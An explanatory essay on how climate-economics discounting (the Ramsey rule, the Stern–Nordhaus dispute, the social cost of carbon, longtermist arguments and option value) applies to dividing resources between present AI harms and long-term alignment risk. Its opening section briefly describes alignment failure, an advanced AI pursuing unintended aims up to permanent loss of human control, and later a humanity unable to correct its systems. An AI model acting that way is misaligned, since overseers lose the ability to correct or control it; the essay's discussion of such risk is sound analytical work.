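# Climate discounting disputes and the choice between present AI harms and long-term AI risk

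## What is being weighed, and how discounting works

Economists use discounting to compare costs and benefits that fall at different dates. They reduce a later amount by a percentage for each year of delay, called the discount rate, or r. Climate economists have argued for decades about how high this rate should be, because people alive now bear the cost of cutting emissions, while much of the damage avoided would fall on people not yet born. The same questions arise when dividing resources between the harms that artificial intelligence (AI) already causes and those that a much more capable AI might cause later.

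A foundation with $10 million to give away, or a regulator with the staff to write one set of rules this year, might have to choose between two goals. One is to reduce present AI harms, meaning damage from AI systems now in use, such as fraud, discrimination, unsafe advice and lost work. The other is to prevent alignment failure, in which an advanced AI system pursues aims its makers did not intend, in the worst case causing permanent loss of human control or human extinction. Climate economists built their tools for a different problem, and few people on either side have applied them to this one, so most of the comparison is analogy and each step needs to be justified.

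Two harms can differ in probability, size and permanence as well as date, though people often describe the choice between present AI harms and long-term AI risk as near against far. Fraud with cloned voices is already happening, while an AI catastrophe may never come. A harm can wipe out one family's savings or end every life on Earth, and some losses last a year or two while others are permanent. These properties vary separately. A chatbot's bad medical advice can kill somebody this afternoon, a harm that is soon, small in scale and permanent. An alignment failure could in principle be early and minor, for example if a system worked towards the wrong target for a month until an engineer noticed and shut it off. Strictly, a discount rate deals only with the date, although some economists include a little of the probability in it as well.

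### Present value

The idea starts from an ordinary loan. In the example that *Debating Climate Economics* (2019) uses, someone who borrows £100 at 3% interest owes £103 a year later. Read backwards, £103 due in a year has a present value of £100. For a longer delay the same division repeats once for each year, so that after t years

present value = later amount ÷ (1 + r)^t

Economists usually do these calculations in real terms, with inflation already removed, so the discount does not reflect money losing its buying power.

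Discounting has a mild effect over a few years but a severe one over generations, because it compounds. Peres (2024), in *Social Discounting and the Tragedy of the Horizon*, gives the example of $1,000 of damage in 50 years, which at 7% a year is valued at $34 today. Frank Ramsey, the Cambridge philosopher and mathematician whose 1928 paper on saving underlies the modern theory, applied the same reasoning to the end of the world. Beard and Kaczmarek, in *Existential Risk, Astronomical Waste, and the Reasonableness of a Pure Time Preference*, quote his remark that everything will die in time, but that this is a long way off and "its present value at compound discount is almost nothing".

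### The Ramsey rule

Interest rates show what borrowers pay. They do not by themselves explain why a society should count a later dollar for less. Ramsey came at this through the question of how much a society ought to save. Beard and Kaczmarek explain the problem with two extreme characters. Someone who does not care when the enjoyment comes, and whose savings always grow, will keep putting consumption off and live in poverty like a miser. Someone who cares only about today will spend everything, borrow more, and end up poor as well. The best plan lies somewhere between, and the discount rate that goes with it is

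r = δ + ηg

Economists call this the Ramsey rule, though, as Beard and Kaczmarek note, the formula is not in the 1928 paper. Its terms are these:

- δ (delta) is pure time preference, the part of the discount rate that gives later wellbeing less weight only because it is later.
- g is the yearly growth rate of consumption, in practice consumption per person.
- η (eta) measures how fast an extra dollar loses value as people grow richer.

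The product ηg is growth discounting, which gives an extra dollar less weight later because people will probably be richer by then and need it less.

The derivation is short. Suppose that an extra dollar, given to someone who consumes an amount c each year, adds wellbeing in proportion to c^(−η). If η is 1, a person twice as rich gets half as much out of the dollar, which is the same as holding that a 1% loss of income hurts equally whoever bears it and whenever it comes. If η is 2, the person twice as rich gets only a quarter as much. Now let consumption grow steadily at rate g, so that after t years it has multiplied by e^(gt), where e is the usual base for continuous growth. The extra dollar then does e^(−ηgt) times as much good as it does today. Give all wellbeing at that date the weight e^(−δt), multiply the two, and the later dollar counts for e^(−(δ + ηg)t) of a present one. That is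 what discounting at the rate δ + ηg amounts to. (With yearly instead of continuous compounding the sum is very slightly off, and nobody minds.)

So r can be well above zero even for someone who gives future people equal weight. If δ is 0 but people keep getting richer, a later dollar counts for less because it goes to somebody better off. If people were getting poorer, g would be negative and a later dollar could count for more than a present one.

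The derivation also relies on heavy simplifications. Oxera's *A formula for success* (2020) notes that the underlying model has identical individuals, no uncertainty and no externalities (costs that one person's choices impose on others). The model gives the value of one extra dollar along a growth path that the economist has already assumed. The algebra above does not cover a loss large enough to alter or end that path.

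### The Stern and Nordhaus figures

The best-known quarrel over these numbers began in 2006, when the British government published a review of the economics of climate change led by the economist Nicholas Stern. It called for strong and immediate cuts in emissions. The Yale economist William Nordhaus (2007), in *A Review of the Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change*, replied that the case for such drastic action rested on two choices, a δ close to zero and a particular value of η, and would not survive more ordinary ones. The two sets of figures, and what each does to $1 million of damage, look like this:

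| | δ | η | g | r | Value today of $1 million of damage in 10 years | Value today of $1 million of damage in 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stern | 0.1% | 1 | 1.3% | 1.4% | about $870,000 | about $249,000 |
| Nordhaus | 1.5% | 2 | about 2% | about 5.5% | about $585,000 | about $4,700 |

Stern's δ reflects only the chance that humanity will not survive to receive the benefit. Oxera calculates that a δ of 0.1% a year implies about a 90% chance of society surviving the next hundred years. Stern otherwise gave later wellbeing equal weight on ethical grounds, while Nordhaus wanted a rate in line with actual investment returns. The Nordhaus total is rounded. Peres gives it as 5.4%, which with the same δ and η would mean growth of 1.95% instead of 2%. That small change raises the hundred-year value from about $4,700 to about $5,200.

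Growth discounting accounts for 2.7 of the 4.1 percentage points between the two rates, and δ for the other 1.4. Accounts of the dispute nonetheless tend to centre on δ, which Peres too names as a main source of disagreement. Swapping the parameters, an exercise that comes from neither economist, shows the difference. If Stern's δ is replaced with Nordhaus's and his η and g are kept, the hundred-year figure falls from $249,000 to about $63,000. If Stern's δ is kept and his η and g are replaced with Nordhaus's, it falls to about $18,000. So a person could agree entirely with Stern about the moral standing of future people and still end up much nearer to Nordhaus, just by expecting faster growth and thinking that money matters less to the rich.

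In the table, the present value of damage ten years off is about one and a half times as large at Stern's rate as at Nordhaus's. For damage a hundred years off, it is more than fifty times as large. The choice of r therefore matters far less to someone who expects an AI catastrophe within a decade than to a climate economist, but it matters just as much to someone who expects one in the next century.

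Governments that use the rule also have to choose values for its terms. The UK Treasury's guidance, as Oxera described it in 2020, had prescribed a rate of 3.5% since 2003 for effects within 30 years, and a declining rate after that. The 3.5% had three parts: 0.5% for δ, 1% for risks that could wipe out a project's benefits, and 2% for growth discounting, with η at 1 and g at 2%. Even a δ of 0.5% makes the welfare of people alive in 139 years count half as much as that of people alive today. Oxera thought newer research could justify a total of 2.45%. That would raise the present value of $1 million of damage in 30 years from about $356,000 to about $484,000, enough to get some rejected projects approved.

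None of the inputs can simply be looked up. Growth has to be forecast. Economists estimate η from behaviour, but it has to represent a society's aversion to inequality among people alive now, to inequality between generations, and to risk, all at once. Estimates based on one of these may differ from estimates based on another. The Treasury used a value of 1, a 2019 study that Oxera cites had a central estimate of 1.5, and some academics who start from ethical thought experiments prefer values between 1.5 and 3.

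### Why the rate mattered so much for climate

Emissions are hard to assess with any method that compounds, because nearly all of the cost of a cut comes early and nearly all of the benefit comes late, after r has had the most time to compound. Carbon dioxide leaves the air so slowly that, on Peres's figures, at least 78% of what a power station emits today will still be there in 50 years. The warming lags behind the emission, and the economic damage lags behind the warming. Weitzman (2007), in *A Review of The Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change*, was himself unsure which interest rate anyone should use, but he agreed with Nordhaus that the conclusions of Stern's formal model came mainly from a very low discount rate.

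The effect is easiest to see in the social cost of carbon, an estimate in dollars of all the future damage from one more tonne of carbon dioxide, discounted to the present. The official US figure, Peres recounts, was $50 under President Obama, dropped to as little as $1 under President Trump, and went back to $51 at the start of President Biden's term. The discount rate was only part of the reason, since the Trump administration also stopped counting damage outside the United States. The effect of the rate is clearer in a 2021 proposal, also in Peres, to lower it to 2%, which would have raised the figure to $125.

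A cleaner test still holds the climate model fixed and varies only the preferences. Dong, Tol and Wang (2025), in *The Weitzman premium on the social cost of carbon*, did this with survey answers from 79,273 people in 76 countries. They converted each person's answers about patience and risk into a δ and an η, then ran the model once per person. The most common result was about $1 per tonne of carbon, the median $7 and the mean about $31. (A tonne of carbon makes about 3.7 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so these are not comparable with the US figures.) Running the model once with everyone's preferences averaged gave $5.40. Because the survey did not measure δ and η directly, they had to scale the answers to match a separate survey of economists, so the dollar amounts are less reliable than the spread between them.

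The gap between $5.40 and $31 comes from the way compounding works. If one person uses Stern's rate and another uses Nordhaus's, their average rate is 3.45%, at which $1 million of damage in 100 years is worth about $34,000 today. But the average of their two present values, $249,000 and $4,700, is about $127,000, which is what a single rate of 2.1% would give. Over a long enough period, the present value at Nordhaus's rate is close to zero, so the average is about half the present value at Stern's.

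The discount rate was decisive for what economists recommended, but it has had less influence on what governments do. Dong and colleagues observe that no country strictly sets its climate policy by the social cost of carbon, and Peres cites a judgement that cost-benefit analysis has played only a minor role in the design of such policies. Many institutions first pick an emissions target and then work out the carbon price that would meet it, so the argument about the future becomes one about the choice of target rather than the formula.

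### Probability, lives and permanence

Economists account for a harm's probability by using expected value, which is the size of a loss multiplied by its probability. For example, a 1% chance of losing $100 million has an expected cost of $1 million. They put deaths on the same scale as money by using the value of a statistical life, which is what people or regulators pay to prevent one expected death, about $10 million in US policy. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to eliminate a 1-in-100,000 risk of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. The figure describes how people trade money against small risks and isn't meant as the price of a particular person's life. Regulators usually raise it as incomes rise, which offsets some of the growth discounting on later deaths.

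Suppose a grant could prevent either $1 million of AI-driven fraud that would otherwise certainly happen this year, or a $1 billion loss that may or may not happen in 20 years. At Stern's rate, $1 billion in 20 years is worth about $757 million today, and at Nordhaus's about $343 million. At both rates, preventing the fraud has the higher expected value if the chance of the later loss is 1 in 1,000, but preventing the later loss does if the chance is 1 in 100. The choice between Stern and Nordhaus changes the answer only if the chance is between about 0.13% and 0.29%. These numbers are invented and don't support any conclusion about real AI risks. A real grant would also hardly ever remove a danger outright. It might lower the chance a little, and someone would have to estimate by how much.

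The billion-dollar loss in that case happens once, but a permanent loss recurs every year. Its present value is the sum of all those yearly losses, each discounted more than the one before. For a loss of $1 million a year forever, starting next year, the sum is $1 million divided by the discount rate r, which is about $71 million at 1.4% and about $18 million at 5.5%. Half of the total comes from the first 13 years at the higher rate and from the first 50 years at the lower rate. At a rate of zero, the sum has no limit.

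## The case for giving future people equal weight

Philosophers who object to discounting mostly object to δ, which counts the same pain for less because it comes later. They can accept growth discounting. In *A Mathematical Theory of Saving*, Ramsey (1928) left δ out of his main argument, calling such discounting "ethically indefensible" and attributing it to weak imagination. Later in the paper he tried a rate of about three-quarters of a percent a year, at which a pleasure today counts for twice as much as the same pleasure a century later and four times as much as one two centuries later.

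Ramsey's remark that the end of the world has almost no present value seems to contradict this. He made it after dinner, to a private Cambridge society, before the paper came out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics* (2023) reports the economist Ken-Ichi Akao's explanation that the remark reflected Ramsey's personal discount rate, while the paper was about the rate a society should use. These views are compatible, because someone can care more about their own century and still think that a government should not.

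Nordhaus traced Stern's near-zero rate of pure time preference (δ) to the British utilitarian tradition. But Mogensen points out in *‘The only ethical argument for positive 𝛿’?* that philosophers hostile to utilitarianism hold the same view. John Rawls, perhaps its most prominent critic, saw no grounds for pure time preference. Simon Caney argues that people's dates of birth don't make them more deserving or their needs less pressing. Stern, who set δ above zero only to account for the chance of extinction, later wrote that ethical principles give little support to discrimination by date of birth.

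The philosopher Derek Parfit made the fullest case. His *Energy Policy and the Further Future* challenged the common belief that it is acceptable to care less about effects in the distant future when choosing social policies, and he returned to the subject in 1992 with the economist Tyler Cowen. *Does a Discount Rate Measure the Costs of Climate Change?* (Tarsney 2017) retells one of his examples. A government can prevent, with certainty and at the same cost, either a minor catastrophe in 100 years or a much greater one in 200. It is hard to think of a reason to choose the minor one. Yet a planner with Nordhaus's δ of 1.5% would prevent 1,000 deaths in 100 years rather than 4,000 in 200.

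Defenders of a positive δ often reply that voters are impatient and that governments should respect what voters want. The philosopher John Broome objects that this gives people not yet born no say in policies that will shape their lives. Tarsney adds that people often regret their impatience and might not want officials to copy it. Even if legislators must obey voters, that doesn't settle what voters ought to choose.

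### Uncertainty, investment and richer descendants

Several good reasons for valuing a later benefit less have nothing to do with δ. One is that the benefit may never arrive. An economist can account for that by multiplying the benefit by its probability. Parfit and Cowen objected that a discount rate uses the date in place of the probability, and a later benefit can be more likely than an earlier one. Tarsney notes that cutting emissions is more certain to avert harm 150 years from now than 50 years from now, since even drastic cuts would change little within 50 years.

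In *Principled Utility Discounting Under Risk*, Mintz-Woo (2019) defends a small positive utility discount rate (δ) to represent the chance that some outside event makes the choice between two policies irrelevant. He requires that the event's probability not depend on the policy, and that the policies be equally good once the event has happened. A supernova close enough to kill everyone on Earth would meet these conditions, but extinction by AI would not if the policy under discussion is meant to prevent it.

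Money can also earn interest, but Ramsey kept this apart from impatience. People's discount rate for money has to match the rate at which they can lend, he wrote, while their discount rate for wellbeing may be quite different. And if descendants are richer, ηg already allows for it. (Tarsney doubts that it does so well for climate, because much of the damage will fall on the poorest people of each later generation, whatever the average income.)

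Suppose two people are equally rich and face equally certain injuries, one in 2030 and the other in 2230, and nobody can gain by investing the cost of prevention. A positive δ still makes the earlier injury count as worse. Only the date itself, or some relationship between the people choosing and the people hurt, could justify this.

### From equal weight to extinction

Climate economists usually assume that later generations will exist and ask how well off they will be, but extinction would prevent those generations from existing. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity, and one that kills everybody. He thought the difference between the two wars was greater than the difference between peace and the 99% war, because only the war that kills everybody also prevents all future lives. He believed most people would disagree.

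Toby Ord built *The Precipice* (2020) on that thought. He applies it to any permanent destruction of humanity's potential, including cases where humanity survives but suffers a lasting loss of control. In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill use it to set priorities. They argue that because so many people could live in the future, the best options in the most important choices facing people today are those that do most for the far future. A milder form of longtermism holds only that improving the far future is a key moral priority of our time.

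An invented case shows how much of this depends on δ. A donor can prevent 20,000 deaths from present AI harms for certain, or lower the chance of human extinction by one in a million. Eight billion people are alive, and if humanity survives, 100 million will be born every year for another million years. Measured in expected lives, with later lives discounted at δ, the cut in extinction risk comes to this:

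| | Present people | Later people | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later people left out | 8,000 | 0 | 8,000 |
| δ = 1.5% | 8,000 | about 6,700 | about 14,700 |
| δ = 0.1% | 8,000 | about 100,000 | about 108,000 |
| δ = 0 | 8,000 | 100 million | about 100 million |

The donor should address present harms if δ is 1.5% and extinction if δ is 0.1%, and the two options are equally good at about 0.83%. Growth discounting accounted for most of the gap between Stern and Nordhaus over climate, but it doesn't apply here because the calculation counts whole lives rather than extra dollars. The ethical argument over δ therefore matters more for extinction than it did for climate.

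When δ is zero, the total also depends heavily on how long humanity would otherwise last and how much the donor can reduce the chance of extinction. If the donation lowered that chance by one in ten billion, it would be worth about 10,000 expected lives, and preventing present harms would again be the better choice. Nobody can measure a change that small, and people who accept the argument so far may still refuse to base the decision on tiny probabilities of vast losses.

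### How much the present would have to give up

Ramsey's rule for saving was that the amount saved, multiplied by the value of one more pound of spending, should equal the gap between present wellbeing and "Bliss", the highest level people could reach. John Maynard Keynes gave him a short proof. If a country that saves £z a year spends £1 of that instead, it falls 1/z of a year behind. It therefore reaches Bliss 1/z of a year later and loses 1/z of a year's worth of the gap.

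In Ramsey's illustration, a family with £500 a year should save about £300. Living on the other £200 gives the family 3 units of wellbeing, which is 5 short of the 8 at Bliss. An extra pound at that level is worth a sixtieth of a unit, so £300 multiplied by that value is also 5. Ramsey admitted that this was far more saving than anyone would normally suggest.

The Cambridge economist Partha Dasgupta raised the same difficulty for the Stern Review in *Accounting for well-being* (2006). He put Stern's δ of 0.1% and η of 1 into a simple model of an economy where investment earns 4% a year. Under those assumptions, the present generation should save 97.5% of its income, whereas Britain at the time saved about 15%.

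The figure follows from the Ramsey rule. On the best path, the return on investment equals δ + ηg, so consumption should grow at (4 − 0.1) ÷ 1, or 3.9% a year. If all income comes from capital earning 4%, people have to reinvest 97.5% of their income to sustain that growth. Mogensen reports that Kenneth Arrow, with δ at zero, arrived at a savings rate of at least two-thirds and found it an unacceptable strain on the present. The same formula gives two-thirds when δ is zero and η is 1.5.

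Dasgupta largely accepted Stern's δ and blamed η for the high saving rate. He did not vary the two separately in that piece, but doing so supports his view. Raising δ to 1.5% and keeping η at 1 still gives a saving rate of 62.5%, while keeping δ at 0.1% and raising η to 2 lowers it to about 49%. A higher η has its own problem, though. In a reply to Nordhaus quoted by Beard and Kaczmarek, Stern and his colleague Chris Taylor worked out that, for people alive now, an η of 3 would make it worth taking money from a wealthy person to give to someone with a fifth as much, even if more than 99% of it were lost on the way.

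Tarsney thinks the objection is about sacrifice and has little to do with time. Helping the distant poor could also take everything a rich country has, and nobody proposes to solve that by counting people for less the farther away they live. An American with a modest sum for charity should prevent two cases of malaria in Ethiopia rather than one in Belize, although Belize is nearer. In the same way, people can decide how much they are prepared to give up and then do as much good with it as they can, whenever the benefits occur.

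The economist Tjalling Koopmans found a stranger version of the problem. If investment always yields a return, a planner always gains by putting consumption off a little longer, and so never consumes anything. Tarsney illustrates this with a man sent to hell by mistake, whom Satan compensates with a one-day pass to heaven that doubles in length for every day he waits to use it, so he keeps waiting and never leaves. If he discounted the future at 51% a day, he would leave, but not if the pass tripled each day instead. That discount rate would also lead him to accept one immediate day in heaven followed by an eternity in hell.

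The sacrifice objection has less force for the AI choice than for national saving. A foundation with $10 million to give away has already decided how much to give up, and a limit on sacrifice does not determine how it should divide the money. But if all the money goes to alignment work, the people who lose are those the foundation would otherwise have protected from fraud or bad medical advice, and they never agreed to give up anything. Mintz-Woo's version of the objection fits their case better. With δ at zero, trivial benefits to enough later people can outweigh large and certain losses to people now. A longtermist can answer that the same thing happens when economists add up trivial benefits to a billion people alive today, so δ is not the cause. Being spared extinction is also not a trivial benefit, if later people count at all.

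### A small loss that never ends

Nordhaus thought a near-zero δ would justify absurdly large payments to avoid small losses in the far future. He imagined a "wrinkle" in the climate system that does nothing until 2200 and then permanently reduces annual world output by a small fraction. Nordhaus (2006), in *The "Stern Review" on the Economics of Climate Change*, set the loss at 0.01% and calculated that Stern's method would justify paying 15% of a year's world consumption today to remove the wrinkle. In the review published in 2007, the loss is 0.1% and the payment is 56%.

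The later pair of numbers is the one to use because it can be checked. With η at 1, losing 0.1% of income hurts people equally however rich they are, so growth doesn't affect the calculation and only δ reduces the weight of future losses. The loss would add up to one year's consumption if it began today, but starting in 2200, it adds up to 0.82 of a year's. Giving up 56% of a single year's consumption does the same harm, since each further cut hurts more than the last. The draft's loss of 0.01% would justify giving up only about 8%. Half of the harm falls after about 2890.

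Put that way, the bargain looks less foolish, since the tiny yearly loss goes on for a very long time. Most people would still turn it down, and many of their reasons would be unrelated to δ. Scientists cannot be certain about the climate of 2200, and richer people with better tools might remove the wrinkle more cheaply in 2150. The example also depends on η as much as on δ. Raising δ from 0.1% to 1.5% cuts the payment to less than 0.4% of a year's consumption, and raising η to 2 instead, with Stern's growth rate, cuts it to about 0.5%.

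Neither of those responses helps much with extinction. Nobody would be alive in 2150 to repair the damage, and η does not affect a calculation that counts lives. Someone who agrees with Nordhaus about the wrinkle could therefore consistently spend a great deal to prevent an AI catastrophe.

### Partiality to one's own time

Parents care more about their own children than about other children without believing that other children matter less. Philosophers call reasons for this kind of partiality agent-relative, because they depend on who is choosing. In *Ethics of the Discount Rate in the Stern Review*, Beckerman and Hepburn complained that the Review had ignored agent-relative reasons. Stern later described partiality as the only ethical argument for a positive δ with some force.

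Mogensen gives the most detailed version of the view that concern may fade as relationships grow more distant, from our children in the next generation to our grandchildren in the one after. But this covers only relatives. A donor in Oslo is no more closely related to a fraud victim in Lagos today than to someone living in Lagos in 2150. Mogensen answers that humanity can act as a group, and nobody is a stranger to that group. Suppose two parents, each with one child, can save two of three drowning people only by working together. If their children are among the three, the parents together have most reason to save them, although neither parent alone has any reason to prefer the other's child to the third person. Mogensen lists risks from AI among the problems that call for this collective view. The view suits an international treaty better than one foundation choosing between two sets of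 strangers.

Even if concern for descendants fades as kinship weakens, it should never fall below the concern owed to a stranger today, because kinship only adds to that concern. A constant δ of 1.5% breaks this limit, since one person today then counts as much as 1,710 people in 500 years, or about 3 million in 1,000 years. The rate therefore has to decline over time. Broome objects that a planner with a declining rate will foreseeably abandon earlier plans. Mogensen considers this no more irrational than two people disagreeing, since later generations are different people with different loyalties.

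He suggests that the weight should never drop below 1/500. If every later life in the invented case gets that minimum, the 100 million expected lives count as the equivalent of 200,000, still ten times the 20,000 that the donor could save today. Mogensen accepts that very large future populations could still dominate the decision. He also regards strong partiality as mostly permitted rather than required. For example, a parent may buy their child an expensive present, but does nothing wrong by buying a cheap one and giving the money saved to children in extreme poverty.

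Beard and Kaczmarek offer a different defence of favouring the present, based on who is able to help. In their example, miners are trapped in two shafts, A and B, and rescuers can pass through a narrow tunnel from A to B but not back. Rescuers in A should give some priority to the miners there, because nobody else can reach them. People alive now are like the miners in A. Only their contemporaries can protect them from AI fraud, whereas many later generations will be able to help the people of 2150. But if extinction threatens this century, the same reasoning supports working to prevent it now, since no later generation could. Beard and Kaczmarek conclude that preferring present wellbeing probably does not weaken the case for reducing such risks.

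### People who may never exist

Setting δ at zero means that equal harms count equally at any date, but it does not imply that a life never beginning is a harm. Most climate arguments don't depend on this question, because a flood in 2150 will hurt people who exist by then, even if today's policies affect which people those are. After extinction, nobody exists to be worse off for not having been born. To get from 8,000 expected lives to 100 million, the longtermist must also claim that the absence of good lives is itself a loss.

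Many people doubt this. The philosopher Jan Narveson wrote that we favour "making people happy, but neutral about making happy people". On that view, extinction is terrible because it kills eight billion people, and the donor should prevent the 20,000 deaths. Dasgupta describes a case that gives some support to a similar view. Suppose we can either save someone who is about to die, who would then have 50 more happy years, or let them die and create a new person who is sure to have 50 equally happy years. The amount of happiness is the same, but many feel a stronger reason to save the existing person.

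Tarsney notes that a discount rate is a poor way to express this doubt. Nearly everyone alive today will be dead in a century, and the people affected after that do not yet exist. Someone who cares less about them has no reason to care even less with each further year.

Complete neutrality also has a problem, which Broome has pressed. A couple could have no child, a child with a good life, or the same child with a better life. If adding a happy person is neither better nor worse than adding nobody, and that means the two are equally good, then having the child with either life is exactly as good as having no child. The two lives must then be equally good, but one is plainly better than the other. Defenders of neutrality therefore have to deny that "neither better nor worse" means "equally good", and some do.

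Many positions lie between neutrality and full weight. In the invented case with δ at zero, the donor should still choose to reduce extinction risk if a possible person counts for only 1/5,000 as much as an existing one. If δ is 0.1%, a possible person would have to count for at least 12% as much.

The argument so far concerns extinction, but an alignment failure might instead leave humanity alive and permanently unable to correct the systems that run its affairs. Later generations would exist whether or not the failure happened, but they would be made up of different people, and those living after a failure would be worse off than those who would have lived without it. Longtermists can object to that loss, as to climate damage, by giving equal weight to people whenever they live, without also claiming that it is bad for people never to be born.

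## The case for market discount rates and gradual action

Someone who gives future people equal weight can still object to a low discount rate, because a project with a poor return may leave those people worse off than another use of the same money. Suppose a government can spend $1 million on a sea wall that will prevent $4 million of damage in 100 years. At Stern's rate of 1.4%, the wall roughly breaks even. But if the government could invest the $1 million at 5.5% a year, which is Nordhaus's rate, it would grow to about $211 million. People living then could pay for the flood damage and have $207 million left.

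Nordhaus's case depends on opportunity cost, which is what a project displaces. In his 2006 reply to Stern, he argued that the best investments now are mostly in physical capital, technology and people's skills, including research into low-carbon energy. A society that made those investments first would be richer later and could then afford to cut emissions faster.

None of this requires anyone to think that later wellbeing matters less. Nordhaus required δ and η together to match the returns people actually get. If capital earns 5.5% and consumption grows at 2%, an η of 1 requires a δ of 3.5%, an η of 2 requires 1.5%, and an η of 3 requires a δ slightly below zero. He objected that Stern's pair implies a return far below what investors were earning, and he denied that ethics supports only Stern's answer. One could instead ask each generation to leave at least as much capital as it inherited,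 or ask society to do its best for the poorest generation. Under the second rule, people today would consume more, since their descendants will probably be richer.

Broome's objection to following voters also applies to markets, because people not yet born cannot trade in them. Peres adds that market behaviour reflects self-interest and cognitive bias rather than political deliberation. Markets also give the rich more say, although this may not favour the present over the future. When Dong and colleagues weighted countries by economic output, the average social cost of carbon rose from about $31 to $43 per tonne of carbon, because the preferences of people in rich countries such as Sweden implied a higher figure.

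That objection is serious if market rates are used to respect people's preferences. It weakens the opportunity-cost argument less, since the unborn would also prefer $211 million to $4 million. But that argument holds only if somebody invests the money and leaves it to the people who will suffer the harm. If the government skips the wall and taxpayers spend the savings on holidays, their descendants get neither the wall nor the money. The inheritance must also be able to make up for the loss, which is impossible after human extinction because nobody would be left to inherit it.

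There is also more than one market rate. In the latest version of Nordhaus's climate model, safe investments earn 2% a year after inflation, and investments as risky as the whole economy earn 7%. The model treats climate projects as half as risky as the economy, which gives a near-term rate of 4.5%. Over a century, $1 million grows to about $7 million at 2%, $82 million at 4.5% and $868 million at 7%. Choosing a rate would be harder still for alignment research, which has no record of financial returns to compare with the market's.

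### A carbon price that rises

Nordhaus called the resulting policy a "climate-policy ramp", with modest emissions cuts at first and sharp ones later. He thought Stern's case for moving faster depended on damage in the distant future. In one of the Stern Review's more pessimistic scenarios, average losses were below 1% of world output in 2050, 2.9% in 2100 and 13.8% in 2200. With almost no discounting, losses in the later centuries made up most of the total, which the Review expressed as a loss of 14.4% "now and forever".

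The ramp comes from DICE (the Dynamic Integrated model of Climate and the Economy), which Nordhaus has revised repeatedly since about 1990. DICE joins a model of economic growth to a simple model of the climate and searches for the path of emissions cuts that makes discounted wellbeing as high as possible. The current version, which Barrage and Nordhaus (2024) describe in *Policies, projections, and the social cost of carbon*, puts the average carbon price under existing policies at about $6 per tonne of carbon dioxide. On its best path, the price reaches $115 by 2050. The model compares four policies:

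| Policy | Emissions avoided in 2050 | Emissions avoided in 2100 | Gain over current policy, present value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current policy | 10% | 22% | none |
| Paris pledges, extended | 27% | 57% | $85 trillion |
| Best path in DICE | 39% | 84% | $120 trillion |
| Warming kept below 2 °C | 55% | 99% | $107 trillion |

Gradual action therefore still means doing much more than governments do now. On the best path, one more tonne emitted in 2025 does $59 of damage, about ten times the current carbon price. The table also shows that, compared with the best path, the stricter 2 °C path would lose about $12 trillion, while staying with current policy would lose $120 trillion. These totals assume that every country takes part and uses the same carbon price, which Barrage and Nordhaus call highly optimistic.

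Nordhaus's models have moved closer to the stronger action Stern supports, though Nordhaus has not adopted Stern's ethics. In a draft of the same paper, Barrage and Nordhaus (2023) lowered δ from 1.5% to 1% and raised η slightly, because market interest rates had fallen. This lowered the average discount rate for 2020 to 2100 from 4.2% to 3.9%. In the published version, they recalculated the rate to allow for risk and nearly doubled their estimate of damage, to 3.1% of world output at 3 °C of warming, partly because they added tipping points to the model. The model's best path allows 2.6 °C of warming by 2100, but limiting warming to 2 °C also passes the cost-benefit test if the discount rate is 2%, or if damage is about three times as high.

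### What the US government did with the rate

American regulators reached a low rate from market evidence too. Under guidance from 2003, federal agencies were supposed to use 3%, based on government bonds, and 7%, based on the pre-tax return on private capital. In November 2023 the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal regulation for the White House, replaced both with 2%, mainly because inflation-adjusted yields on government bonds had fallen. Damage of $1 million 100 years from now is worth about $1,200 today at 7%, $52,000 at 3% and $138,000 at 2%.

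The following month the Environmental Protection Agency adopted a social cost of carbon of about $190 per tonne of carbon dioxide, using a discount rate of about 2%. The earlier official figure was $51. Independent estimates at the same rate were similar. *Comprehensive evidence implies a higher social cost of CO2* (Rennert and colleagues, 2022) estimated $185, with a range from $44 to $413, and DICE gives $176. At a constant 5%, DICE gives only $32. Barrage and Nordhaus found that estimates from different models agree fairly closely when they use the same discount rate.

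President Trump reversed both decisions in January 2025. In one executive order, he disbanded the group of agencies that had produced the official carbon figures and withdrew its work. In another, he told the budget office to bring back the 2003 guidance, with its discount rates of 3% and 7%. Since May 2025, the budget office has told agencies not to put a dollar value on greenhouse gas damage unless a law plainly requires it.

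These reversals are a practical problem for any ramp, because it depends on later governments keeping a promise to do more. An AI regulator that plans to spend little now and more in ten years takes the same risk.

### Waiting for better information

DICE has perfect foresight, as *Assessing the costs of historical inaction on climate change* explains of an earlier version. It computes policies as if everyone already knew what future cuts would cost and how much harm warming would do, so its ramp does not come from learning. People often defend a slow start by saying that we will know more later, but that is a separate argument.

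Suppose a regulator can spend $20 million to prevent a harm of $100 million. There is a 30% chance the danger is real, and a few years of research will settle whether it is. Acting now prevents $30 million of expected harm for $20 million, an expected gain of $10 million. If the regulator waits and pays only if the research confirms the danger, the expected cost falls to $6 million and the expected gain rises to $24 million. So the regulator should wait, even though acting now would also be worthwhile.

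This assumes that protection will still work once the research is done. Any chance that it will be too late reduces the gain from waiting, and acting now is the better choice if that chance is above about 58%. For a harm of $1 billion, with the other numbers unchanged, the threshold is only about 5%. It falls because the loss from waiting too long grows with the harm, while waiting saves at most the cost of the protection.

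Acting early on climate change and waiting both have effects that nobody can undo. A company that closes a power station early, or builds equipment to capture carbon, cannot get all its money back if warming turns out to be mild. But if it waits, most of the carbon dioxide it emits in the meantime will stay in the air for decades. Nordhaus accepted that the right timing depends partly on how irreversible climate change and its damage are.

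### Delaying a risky technology

With AI, adopting the technology may be the step that is hard to undo. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy in which each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. If the new technology turns out to have disastrous uses, the sectors using it suffer damage in proportion to its capability, and some cannot switch back. The paper's example is chatbots in secondary schools, which might be impossible to remove even after it became clear that they harmed learning.

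Every year without a disaster makes it less likely that one is coming. A sector should adopt the new technology once

this year's gain > chance of a disaster this year × chance of being unable to switch back × value lost if stuck

The value lost includes the damage and the output that the old technology would have produced. To illustrate, Acemoglu and Lensman assumed a 20% chance that a disaster lies ahead, arriving after 20 years on average. Half the sectors using the technology at that point would be stuck with it, and the damage would be between one and five times a sector's output. After 20 years without a disaster, the chance that one still lies ahead falls to about 8%, and after 40 years to about 3%.

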